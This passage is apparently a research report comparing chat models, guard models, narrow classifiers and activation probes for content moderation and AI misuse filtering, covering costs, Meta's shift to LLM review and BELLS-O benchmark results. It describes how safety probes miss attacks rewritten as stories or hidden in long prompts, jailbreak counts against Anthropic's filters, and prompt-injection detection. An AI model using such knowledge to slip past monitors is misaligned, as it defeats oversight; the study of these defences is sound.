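Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a pipeline of two guard models in which the first costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the pipeline costs 43% as much as running the larger model on everything, and the smaller model accounts for 77% of the pipeline's cost, which matches the share the paper reports. Because the first model costs about a third as much as the second and runs on all traffic, the pipeline could save at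 most about two thirds, even if the first model passed nothing on.

The opposite problem arises when the first stage is almost free. Meta (2026) classifies data for privacy purposes using simple rules that settle about 85% of cases within milliseconds, and sends the other 15% to an LLM at roughly 400 times the cost per case. If every case goes through the rules first, the LLM accounts for about 98% of the bill. Anthropic needed a cheaper first stage, but Meta would save money by improving its rules to settle more cases.

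### Pipelines in use

OpenAI's small classifiers for biology and self-harm, which select content for Safety Reasoner, have an easier task than most first stages because they only have to recognize a subject. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the biology classifier determines whether content relates to biology at all. It doesn't have to tell a student from someone planning an attack, so it can have a very high detection rate. The drawback is that students' questions also go to Safety Reasoner.

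That may help explain why safety reasoning's share of computing power has reached 16%, although OpenAI doesn't say how much went to biology or self-harm. At that share, OpenAI spent 19 cents on safety reasoning for every dollar of computing spent on everything else. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, OpenAI says the misalignment monitoring it added to its Astra model still used significant computing power in late 2026.

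DoorDash users exchange over 4 million messages a day. Some business staff suggested sending them all to an LLM, which would cost $730,000 a year at $0.0005 a message. The engineers rejected the idea because of the delay and the cost. A summary published with the talk refers to replacing LLM-only pipelines, but Pereira describes such a pipeline only as a proposal.

*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a company blog post, describes a message moderation system whose first version had three stages. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, and a fast, cheap LLM raised the share cleared to 99.8%. A slower, more precise LLM then scored the remaining 0.2% from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, the engineers had about 10 million data points, which they used to train their own classifier, and it replaced the first two stages.

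The classifier now answers most messages in under 300 milliseconds, while those it flags can take up to three seconds. According to the blog post, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave 0.2% for the LLM. In the later talk, the LLM's share is "less than 10%". Pereira doesn't explain the difference. At 4 million messages a day, the LLM would cost $4 a day if it handled 0.2% of them and $200 if it handled 10%, compared with $2,000 if it handled every message.

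Incidents of verbal abuse fell by about half after launch. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. It also can't show whether an LLM that read every message would have prevented more incidents.

DoorDash found that its classifier cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they never reached the LLM, which might have understood them. The team typically learns of such gaps when an incident reaches its safety staff. To fix this one, it had to find enough of these messages to retrain the classifier.

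Google Ads used a more elaborate first stage. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for sexual content and similar violations among 400 million advertising images collected over 30 days. The software selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations, or scored highly on older models. It removed duplicates and images the LLM had already reviewed, then picked a varied sample. That left about 400,000 images, or 0.1%, for the LLM to judge.

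The software then copied each verdict to nearly identical images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations but also repeated any mistakes. At $0.0005 an image, the LLM would have cost $200 instead of $200,000.

The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an older non-LLM model, and with higher precision. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy. Qiao and colleagues don't estimate how many violations remained among the images the LLM never judged, so the figures are better evidence that the pipeline is affordable than that it catches most violations.

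TikTok's evidence has the same weakness. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each new video with a collection of known risky ones and drops 97.5% of traffic. A fine-tuned model that handles images and text then judges the rest. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, automatic enforcement actions rose by 41% on average and precision improved. But the 50,000 videos in the main accuracy test all came from the 2.5% that had passed the first stage, so the test doesn't measure violations that the first stage missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that risk.

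TikTok's pipeline reportedly costs 1.5% as much as running the larger model on everything. By the formula, it should cost at least 2.5% as much, even if its first stage is free, because it passes 2.5% of traffic to the larger model. Either TikTok saved money in some other way, or the two percentages measure different things.

### Training a small model on a large model's labels

DoorDash's second version uses distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This makes the chat model's cost mostly fixed. A million labels at $0.0005 each cost $500, compared with $200,000 for reviewers paid 20 cents a decision. The operator can then run the small model on as many posts as it likes for very little money.

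The larger model can also supply finer labels than user complaints do. Pereira says that DoorDash's first training set combined harmless messages with ones bad enough that someone complained. The classifier learned to give nearly everything a very high or very low score. The engineers then found messages in between by using a moderation service that took seconds to respond, which was too slow for live chat but didn't matter for training.

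The small model's quality depends on those labels. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports that three LLMs voted on each item in the media-bias experiment mentioned earlier, producing over 48,000 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels. The article also reports that models trained to follow instructions tend to label too little as abuse, while those trained on human feedback tend to label too much. A classifier trained on either kind of model's labels would probably err in the same direction.

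One way to limit this is to discard the larger model's mistakes before training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MCoT*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers with reasoning for each image and its text, and kept only the answers that matched the existing label. They used these answers to train Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters. This raised its accuracy on a test of hateful memes from 65% to 78%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 81%. A version trained without the reasoning reached 74%. The small model learns more from each label this way, but somebody still has to provide correct labels.

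A small model that reasons may also lose much of its speed. On a set of Twitter posts, the original Gemma model took 0.13 seconds per item, while the trained version took 1.67 seconds because it also used tools to read text, describe images and detect objects. Training it to use the tools selectively reduced the time to 0.86 seconds but lowered accuracy from 66% to 63%.

DoorDash now repeats the process. Pereira's *After It Works* describes a loop in which the LLM's judgments become training data for the classifier, which can then handle more messages without the LLM. But the LLM judges only the messages that the classifier sends it, so its labels can't correct the classifier when it wrongly clears abuse, as it did with the messages containing abbreviations.

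Checking random posts that the classifier cleared can reveal its misses, but it takes a lot of work. In the worked example, the classifier clears about 895,000 posts, of which 50 are harmful. The chat model would need to check about 1.8 million cleared posts to find 100 harmful ones. That would cost only $900, but even with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the model would also flag about 5,400 harmless posts that people would have to sort through. Finding misses through complaints takes much less work, but complaints come after the harm.

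### Probes that read a model's activations

AI companies can use a cheap first-stage filter that most social platforms lack. When a model such as Claude processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize harmful requests or replies from these activations. The probe adds little cost because the model already computes the activations to answer the user. A social platform doesn't normally run posts through a language model, so it would have to pay to compute the activations first.

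Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many. Probes also use less memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small chat model with a probe needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB, while the same model with a separate guard model needed 8.0 to 22.8 GB.

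Anthropic replaced the expensive first stage of its pipeline with a probe. The table compares four versions of its filter, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third column gives the number of serious ways paid testers found to get around the filter.

| | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
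|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard models for prompts and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard model for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Compute use falls sharply because the probe needs almost none and passes only 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. The security gain is less certain. Testers found one serious jailbreak in the last version and two in the single guard model, a difference that could be luck.

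The first Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. If that system cost about as much as the first version in the table, the probe version would add about 0.8%. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's own estimate is close to this, at roughly 1%.

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a pipeline in which the probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. This pipeline had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars were wide and most overlapped.

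Probes that use little compute can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. One standard design, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones, while the design that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 3%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, that probe missed 42%, twice the share that Flash missed. If a probe with this weakness cleared those requests before they reached Flash, the pipeline would miss attacks that Flash might have caught.

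*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent probe that did better than chat models on one demanding test. The team trained it at the AI company Reflection AI on more than a million passages from conversations with AI agents. This is another case of distillation, because an LLM had labelled each passage by working through a series of questions about the company's policy. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general model with the policy in its prompt, caught 72.7%.

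The probe's lead is smaller than it appears from those numbers. It also wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. When the task was only to flag conversations that contained something harmful, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also raised fewer false alarms on isolated questions about cybersecurity. The probe's main advantage was in finding which part of a long conversation was harmful.

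Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the model. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the model's four graphics processors reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth processor for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's summary. But that setup uses 25% more processors for slightly less output, so sharing looks like the better choice unless the extra processor can serve several copies of the model.

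Probes also require some of the setup work that prompts avoid. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents information, so an update may make it unreliable. The Reflection AI probe applies a single fixed policy, so changing the rules would require new labels and retraining, although a chat model could do the labelling.

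## Staffing, budgets and management targets

A narrow classifier needs engineers to train it, people to label its examples and reviewers to decide the cases it can't. The third premise in the case for replacement is that a chat model could reduce the need for all of them. Managers may also want smaller teams for reasons unrelated to how well the filter works.

### Control moves to policy staff

A prompt lets a policy team change a filter without waiting for engineers. Bernard reports a 2025 conference talk in which Willner compared the older way of writing policy to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel", because retraining classifiers or outsourced moderators takes months. Willner's company sells an alternative to the older method, but the point about moderators is fair, since people also have to learn a new rule.

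Small organizations without a machine-learning team, such as a gardening forum run by a volunteer, probably gain the most control. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, says its customers have an LLM judge posts through a feature called "Triage by Persona", which they can adapt to each community.

Larger organizations may choose chat models in order to need fewer engineers, but this is an inference. Meta expects to need fewer people to review posts, but says its experts will still write the policies, train and evaluate the AI systems, and monitor them after release.

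### One supplier for many filters

A large platform may run hundreds of classifiers, each with its own training data, threshold and maintainer. A manager could replace many of them with one chat model and a folder of prompts, and deal with one supplier. The claim that this motivates the switch is again mostly an inference, though a few cases fit. Meta used Google's Gemini for both moderation and customer support, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. On Discourse's forum, a user who was about to lose access to the toxicity classifier Perspective asked whether forums could move to a general LLM, as they had for spam filtering.

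Jigsaw's Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so many sites will need a replacement. According to *Perspective API*, Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits in February and will not help users migrate. Perspective handled about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to OODA Loop, and Jigsaw later reported almost four times that.

There is much less evidence about where those users are going. Discourse staff recommend the company's own AI plugin, which they describe as more flexible and cheaper. The claim about cost is odd, since Perspective is free. One forum owner, who had found that an older Gemini model alone was not enough for their community, was advised to try a newer version. Moderation API, which sells a dedicated moderation service, is also trying to attract Perspective's users. It promises to move them in under an hour and offers custom models trained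 on their own data, so some sites may swap one classifier for another. Both companies are selling a product, and neither says how many sites have moved.

The closure also shows a risk of relying on one supplier. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for researchers who had used the classifier as a measuring instrument. A researcher who scored comments with it in 2020 won't be able to score new ones the same way in 2027. An operator that runs 20 filters on one chat model has to retest all of them when the supplier retires that model, whereas an operator with 20 classifiers from different suppliers has to replace only one when a supplier closes.

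### Targets for AI adoption

The best-documented targets are Meta's. In August 2026, Reuters reported on Meta's plan to become "AI native", with AI agents doing much of the daily work alongside smaller teams of people. According to Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026), the report said that Meta "explored" shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, and that the effort soon met an employee revolt and disappointing productivity. Klaric (2026) summarizes it more strongly in *The Pulse*, writing that Meta's leaders decided on the 60% cut before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind. Neither summary mentions moderation teams, so the episode is evidence of company-wide pressure but not of a quota for content review.

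Meta had already begun to automate a related kind of judgment. In 2025, NPR obtained documents showing that AI would take over many of the risk assessments that staff made before the company released product updates, including those on violent content and risks to young people. One motive, according to The Public's Radio, which carried the story, was a long push to move faster amid competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others. Fortune (2025) reports that Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought some automation would help but that pushing it too far would lower the quality of reviews.

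An automation target measures how many decisions a model makes, whether or not they are right. A manager who has to automate 90% of reviews by December can do so by sending more posts to the model, even if its error rate is too high. Meta's stated policy is to wait until the technology has beaten its existing systems in all of its tests. A target is compatible with that policy if it is only a forecast of when the models will pass, but the two conflict if a model fails a test in November and the manager still has to meet the December deadline.

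### Contracts that are easy to end

Companies can often shrink an outsourced workforce by letting a contract expire, which is probably easier than dismissing their own employees. This motive is an inference, but Meta's cuts are consistent with it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as a supplier of Meta's reviewers. By June, the first people to lose work were those employed by contractors whose agreements Meta had not renewed, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta has thousands of contract reviewers, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that the company did not say how many would go.

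The Financial Times reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality. A saving that large is hard to explain by contractors' pay alone. At $20 an hour, the illustrative reviewer rate used earlier, $2 billion would pay for about 50,000 full-time reviewers. Unless Meta's vendors charge several times that rate, the estimate must include other savings, such as the pay of Meta's own staff.

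TikTok presented its 2025 moderator layoffs as part of a reorganization of its trust and safety work. Bernard's account of the layoffs includes no error rates for the moderators or for the AI systems meant to replace them.

### Quick demonstrations and late failures

A developer can write a prompt in the morning, try it on 100 posts and show colleagues the results that afternoon. Most of the model's rarer mistakes won't appear in such a small test. Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, found that LLMs typically failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it condemns in at least 15–20% of cases, Bernard reports. A post that quotes a slur to object to it is an example of counterspeech.

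If 2% of a platform's posts are counterspeech and the model wrongly flags 15–20% of them, a test of 100 random posts would include about two counterspeech posts and have a roughly 70% chance of showing no such errors. Across a million posts, the model would wrongly flag 3,000 to 4,000 counterspeech posts. Gligoric's team reduced these errors substantially by having the model reason before it answered, but an operator can apply this fix only if it knows about the problem.

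Managers may approve chat models on the strength of early demonstrations, but this is an inference. There is better evidence that organizations discover failures late. DoorDash learned from incidents that its classifier was clearing abuse written in abbreviations, so the problem is not limited to chat models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025, but does not specify what kind of system had the bug. Late discovery is awkward with a chat model because the staff savings can come first, and the people who would have handled complaints may have left before the complaints arrive.

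### Meta's tests and announcements

Meta had greatly reduced its enforcement mistakes before the new models took over much of the reviewing. In January 2025 it announced changes to allow more speech, and it later narrowed the focus of its automated systems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. An operator can therefore avoid many wrongful removals by changing when its existing filters act, though this doesn't mean that each decision became four times as reliable, since a company that removes fewer posts has fewer chances to remove the wrong ones.

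In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, published in December 2025, Meta said it would move to more advanced models over the next few years and reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate. It also described a test in which LLMs detected celebrity impersonation better than both human reviewers and its existing automation. This is the closest Meta has come to publishing a comparison of LLMs with classifiers, but it gave no numbers.

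The following March, Meta (2026) released more figures and announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and deploy the new systems wherever they consistently did better than its current methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The table lists the main results Meta has released, including two figures it gave to journalists later in 2026.

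| Result | Compared with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection of celebrity impersonation | Human reviewers and existing automation | Any figures |
| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | Review teams | The starting rate and the meaning of "mistake rate" |
| 5,000 scam attempts found per day | Review teams, which had caught none of these | The total number of attempts and the false alarms |
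| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Presumably the period before | The number of fake accounts that remained |
| 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Presumably the period before | The number of legitimate ads blocked |
| 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found | Human reviewers | Sample size, error rates, policies and languages |

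The result for sexual solicitation is impressive however "mistake rate" is defined, but its meaning depends on that definition, which is missing. Suppose the review teams removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If the mistake rate is the share of removals that are wrong, the AI would have cut it from 10% to 4%. But because the AI also caught twice as many real violations, it would have removed 1,800 posts correctly and 75 wrongly. The number of legitimate posts removed would have fallen by only a quarter.

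Meta says that before it deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible standard, but it means that a "mistake" is probably a disagreement with those reviewers. If they all misunderstand a dialect in the same way, a model that shares their misunderstanding would score well.

### Half of human review requests

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that would have gone to people, and that the company planned to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figures to four people familiar with the matter and says the plan covers advertisements as well as posts.

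The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, wrongly describes a 90% cut in review requests for certain content as a cut in staff. Staff numbers could fall by much less than requests if the remaining cases take longer to judge or if reviewers move to checking the models.

The reports mainly describe LLMs replacing human reviewers, since review requests are cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, typically after software or a user had flagged the post. They do not say that Meta has switched off its classifiers. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) says the Guardian described Meta's systems in November as a combination of LLMs and older filtering algorithms. That resembles a staged pipeline in which a language model has replaced the person at the last stage.

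The Financial Times also reported that Meta had told staff to stop using Gemini for moderation and switch to Muse Spark, the company's own model. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) describes Muse Spark as a model trained on the decisions of human moderators. This is only partly right, because Muse Spark is a general model from Meta's Superintelligence Labs and Meta did not build it from moderation records alone. The Decoder reports that "the models" learned from reviewers' past decisions, and heise online mentions training data that included decisions on appeals before it discusses Muse Spark. The training on moderation decisions may therefore have applied to Gemini, Muse Spark or both. Meta's March announcement names neither model.

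If Meta did train Muse Spark further on those decisions, the version that moderates posts is closer to a guard model than to a chat model with a prompt. It would still depend on reviewers. RedUSERS points out that Meta loses a source of training data as it cuts human moderation, while language and behaviour on its platforms keep changing. Appeals against removals can provide training data on posts the model should have left up, but not on harmful posts it missed.

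### The employees' accounts and Meta's reply

In November 2026, several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly. One said that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams". *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage from the article reporting that some teams had been cut by half or two-thirds. The employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that it no longer existed. An employee also told the Guardian that Meta was removing both full-time staff who handled complex cases and lower-paid contractors in places such as Kenya.

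The employees also said that the AI systems often took down harmless posts and struggled with nuance, especially outside English. It had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Insiders had similarly told the Financial Times in June that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models performed. Meta rejected that criticism.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. This is weak evidence about AI moderation because the group may have become better known or searched harder, and nobody has published how many of the takedowns involved an AI decision. Meta said it made most of the takedowns in Brazil, one of the countries the group tracked, to comply with court orders or election rules.

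The last result in the table comes from Meta's reply to the Guardian. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives the full statement, in which Meta said that the new systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. These are relative differences, so if human reviewers wrongly removed 100 of every 10,000 posts they judged, the new systems would wrongly remove 87. If the reviewers found 80 of every 100 violations, the systems would find 88.

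Meta and its employees could both be right. One employee told the Guardian that mistakes can happen at a greater scale because automated systems work faster than people. If the models make 13% fewer mistakes per post but judge 15% more posts, the total number of mistakes stays about the same, and if they judge even more posts, it rises. The average can also hide more frequent mistakes in some languages. Suppose all languages start with the same error rate, then mistakes fall by 20% in the languages that account for 90% of reviews and rise by 50% in the rest. The average would still be 13% fewer mistakes.

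Meta publishes one overall measure of wrongful removals, which it calls precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, compared with more than 90% and more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025. Removals therefore seem to have become slightly more accurate, at least on Instagram, while LLMs were taking over reviews. This is the best public evidence against the view that moderation as a whole was getting worse. But it covers the period before the Guardian's interviews, and it doesn't separate decisions by people, classifiers and LLMs. Meta's *Precision* (2025) also defines the measure in terms of pieces of content, whereas Repro Uncensored counted accounts.

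In the same enforcement report, Meta credits LLMs with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. Prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often people see such content, fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. That would be a drop of nearly 30%, but part of it could come from a change in measurement. Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. A longer-term problem is that if the model that removes posts and the model that measures prevalence misclassify the same posts, the estimate will leave out violating posts that Meta failed to remove.

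### The case against relying on human reviewers

Human review was a terrible job for many reviewers, though people who object to the cuts sometimes write as if it had worked well. Former outsourced moderators in Kenya who took legal action against Meta described severe mental health problems after reviewing graphic content for as little as $1.50 an hour. Meta now wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of such material. This would be a substantial benefit even if the models were no more accurate than people, but it would not compensate the reviewers who lose their income.

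Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When Meta checks a sample of removals, it may have two people label the same post and bring in a third if they disagree. Changes in reviewer training can shift the results for a whole platform. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. A test that counts a model's disagreements with human reviewers as mistakes will sometimes penalize the model when the reviewer was wrong.

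Language coverage may be the strongest argument for the change. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any of them as needed. Hiring and training reviewers for a small language takes much longer, especially when a crisis breaks out. The size of the improvement is still hard to judge, because Meta doesn't say what share of people online the original 80 languages covered.

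Wider coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and employees who spoke to the Guardian said the systems were especially weak outside English. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the independent board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the prospect of better moderation in neglected languages and less harm to reviewers. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. If Meta broke down its 13% figure by language, outsiders could see whether moderation in smaller languages was improving as well as expanding.

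## Which kind of filter makes fewer mistakes

The fourth premise in the case for replacement is that a chat model makes no more mistakes than whatever it replaces. Meta's published figures compare its language models with human reviewers, so they can't show whether a chat model makes fewer mistakes than a classifier. The broadest direct test of this is BELLS-O, in which Waibl and colleagues ran 33 filters from 17 developers on the same material.

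### How BELLS-O tested the filters

The content moderation test covers 11 kinds of harm, with 100 harmful requests for each. In most categories the team wrote 30 requests, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with a language model. They added 300 harmless requests. Two team members approved every item, keeping only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A second set of 1,300 requests with replies tests whether a filter can judge a chatbot's replies.

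In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests, but another Mistral model had written the generated ones. The team suspected that the two models' shared style made those requests easier for the filter to recognize, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase all 380 of them. The Mistral filter's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed. Any test could have the same flaw if its examples are written by a model related to one being tested.

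Every chat model received the same short prompt, which asked it to "classify the following prompt as harmful or not" and answer with a digit. Guard models used their own input formats. A shared prompt treats developers equally, but it suits some models better than others. In a trial on the same requests, longer instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. An operator that tests several prompts on its own data could therefore beat some of the published scores.

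### Results for content moderation

The table shows seven of the 24 systems that judged requests.

| System | Kind | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chat model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | Chat model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
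| OpenAI's moderation classifier | Narrow classifier | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chat model | 74.0% | 0.0% | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

Across requests and replies, the best systems of both classes caught 93–96% of harmful items, and Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the classes. On requests, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b differed by about 15 items out of 1,100. The median specialized system was about five times faster than the median chat model, partly because many specialized systems ran locally, with no network delay. Among systems called over the internet, the specialized ones were still about three times faster.

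Chat models and guard models tied. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which is narrow in the sense used here, scored about 20 percentage points below the best of them. It did worst on scams and manipulation (38%), privacy (46%) and a category that includes cheating and spam (47%), probably because its fixed list of harms doesn't cover them well. On the other eight categories it averaged 85%, compared with 96% for Qwen3Guard. An operator that uses an off-the-shelf classifier like this one would probably catch more with a good chat model, but a good guard model would catch just as much and respond faster.

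The choice of model matters more than whether it is a specialized classifier or a chat model. Specialized classifiers caught between 18% and 95% of harmful requests, and chat models caught between 62% and 94%. Some chat models also missed many requests in particular categories. GPT-5.2 caught 67% of self-harm requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38%, while Qwen3Guard, a specialized classifier, caught 91%. One possible reason is that these requests can read as cries for help, which a chat model might not call "harmful" unless its prompt explains that the operator wants to find them.

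Several chat models were better at detecting harmful replies than harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of harmful replies but 65% of harmful requests. This is probably because a reply contains the dangerous information itself, while a request may only hint at what the user wants.

The test included only 300 harmless requests, too few to rank the leading filters by false positive rate. A filter that flagged none of them could still have a true false positive rate as high as 1.3%, according to the team's 95% interval.

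### Results for jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules. Waibl and colleagues tested jailbreak detection on 19,049 prompts from four datasets. About a tenth of these were harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. They tested prompt injection detection separately on 2,228 prompts. The table shows the share of attacks caught, followed by the share of harmless prompts flagged.

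| System | Kind | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% / 81.9% | 95.6% / 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% / 58.5% | 92.1% / 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chat model | 88.2% / 14.7% | 69.2% / 2.6% |

Chat models had a higher median detection rate than dedicated detectors on three of the four jailbreak datasets, but their biggest advantage was fewer false alarms. The median chat model flagged 14.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with 50.4% for the median dedicated detector. GPT-5.2 had the highest detection rate of any chat model, at 90.5%, and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts. The closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much as the dedicated detectors.

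How much this result matters depends on what an operator wants to block. The team was testing for harmful intent, so it labelled harmless requests in jailbreak form as harmless. A company that wants to stop every attempt to manipulate its model, whatever the user is asking for, would count many of the resulting "false alarms" as correct. The team also ran most specialized systems only on their main task, so it did not test Qwen3Guard and the other leading guard models on the jailbreaks. Chat models beat dedicated jailbreak detectors, but they might not beat a good guard model at detecting jailbreaks.

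Newer chat models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate rose by only about one point. GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2, so an operator can't assume that the latest model is the best detector.

The two dedicated detectors beat every chat model on prompt injection. This may be partly because the shared prompt asked about harm, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. A chat model that cleared such an instruction may have answered the question correctly. A prompt written to detect injections might narrow PIGuard's 23-point lead over gpt-oss-120b.

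### Why a 2025 study found that chat models were better

An earlier study from the same project, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), found that chat models clearly outperformed specialized filters. It asked six chat models whether requests were harmful and compared their answers with those of five commercial filters. On a score that combined detection and false positives, GPT-4 reached 0.93 and the best filter 0.82. The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods tend to overtake specialized ones as computing power grows.

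The choice of filters explains much of this result. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught almost none of the plainly harmful requests, but BELLS-O classes both product lines as jailbreak detectors and doesn't use them for content moderation. The best of the five "specialized" systems, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a chat model, GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

Mariaccia and colleagues also broke detection down by category for Llama Guard 4, a well-known guard model. Its detection rate averaged 63% across the 11 categories, compared with 85% for GPT-4. It also did poorly in BELLS-O, catching 70% of harmful requests. The 2025 comparison did not include the guard models that tied with chat models in 2026, such as Qwen3Guard. Mariaccia worked on both studies, and the later one is presented as a refinement of the first. The later study's jailbreak results still favour chat models.

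In the 2025 study, chat models also often answered requests that they had classified as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A model's refusals can therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter.

### Borderline posts and local rules

BELLS-O leaves out borderline content, where Kath and colleagues, among others, expect chat models to help most. The omission may also make Qwen3Guard look better than it is. That model has a middle label, "controversial", which BELLS-O counted as harmful. Counting it as harmless would have lowered the model's detection rate on requests from 94.9% to 82.3%. An operator that blocks everything labeled controversial will probably block some legitimate posts too, and a test without borderline content can't measure how many.

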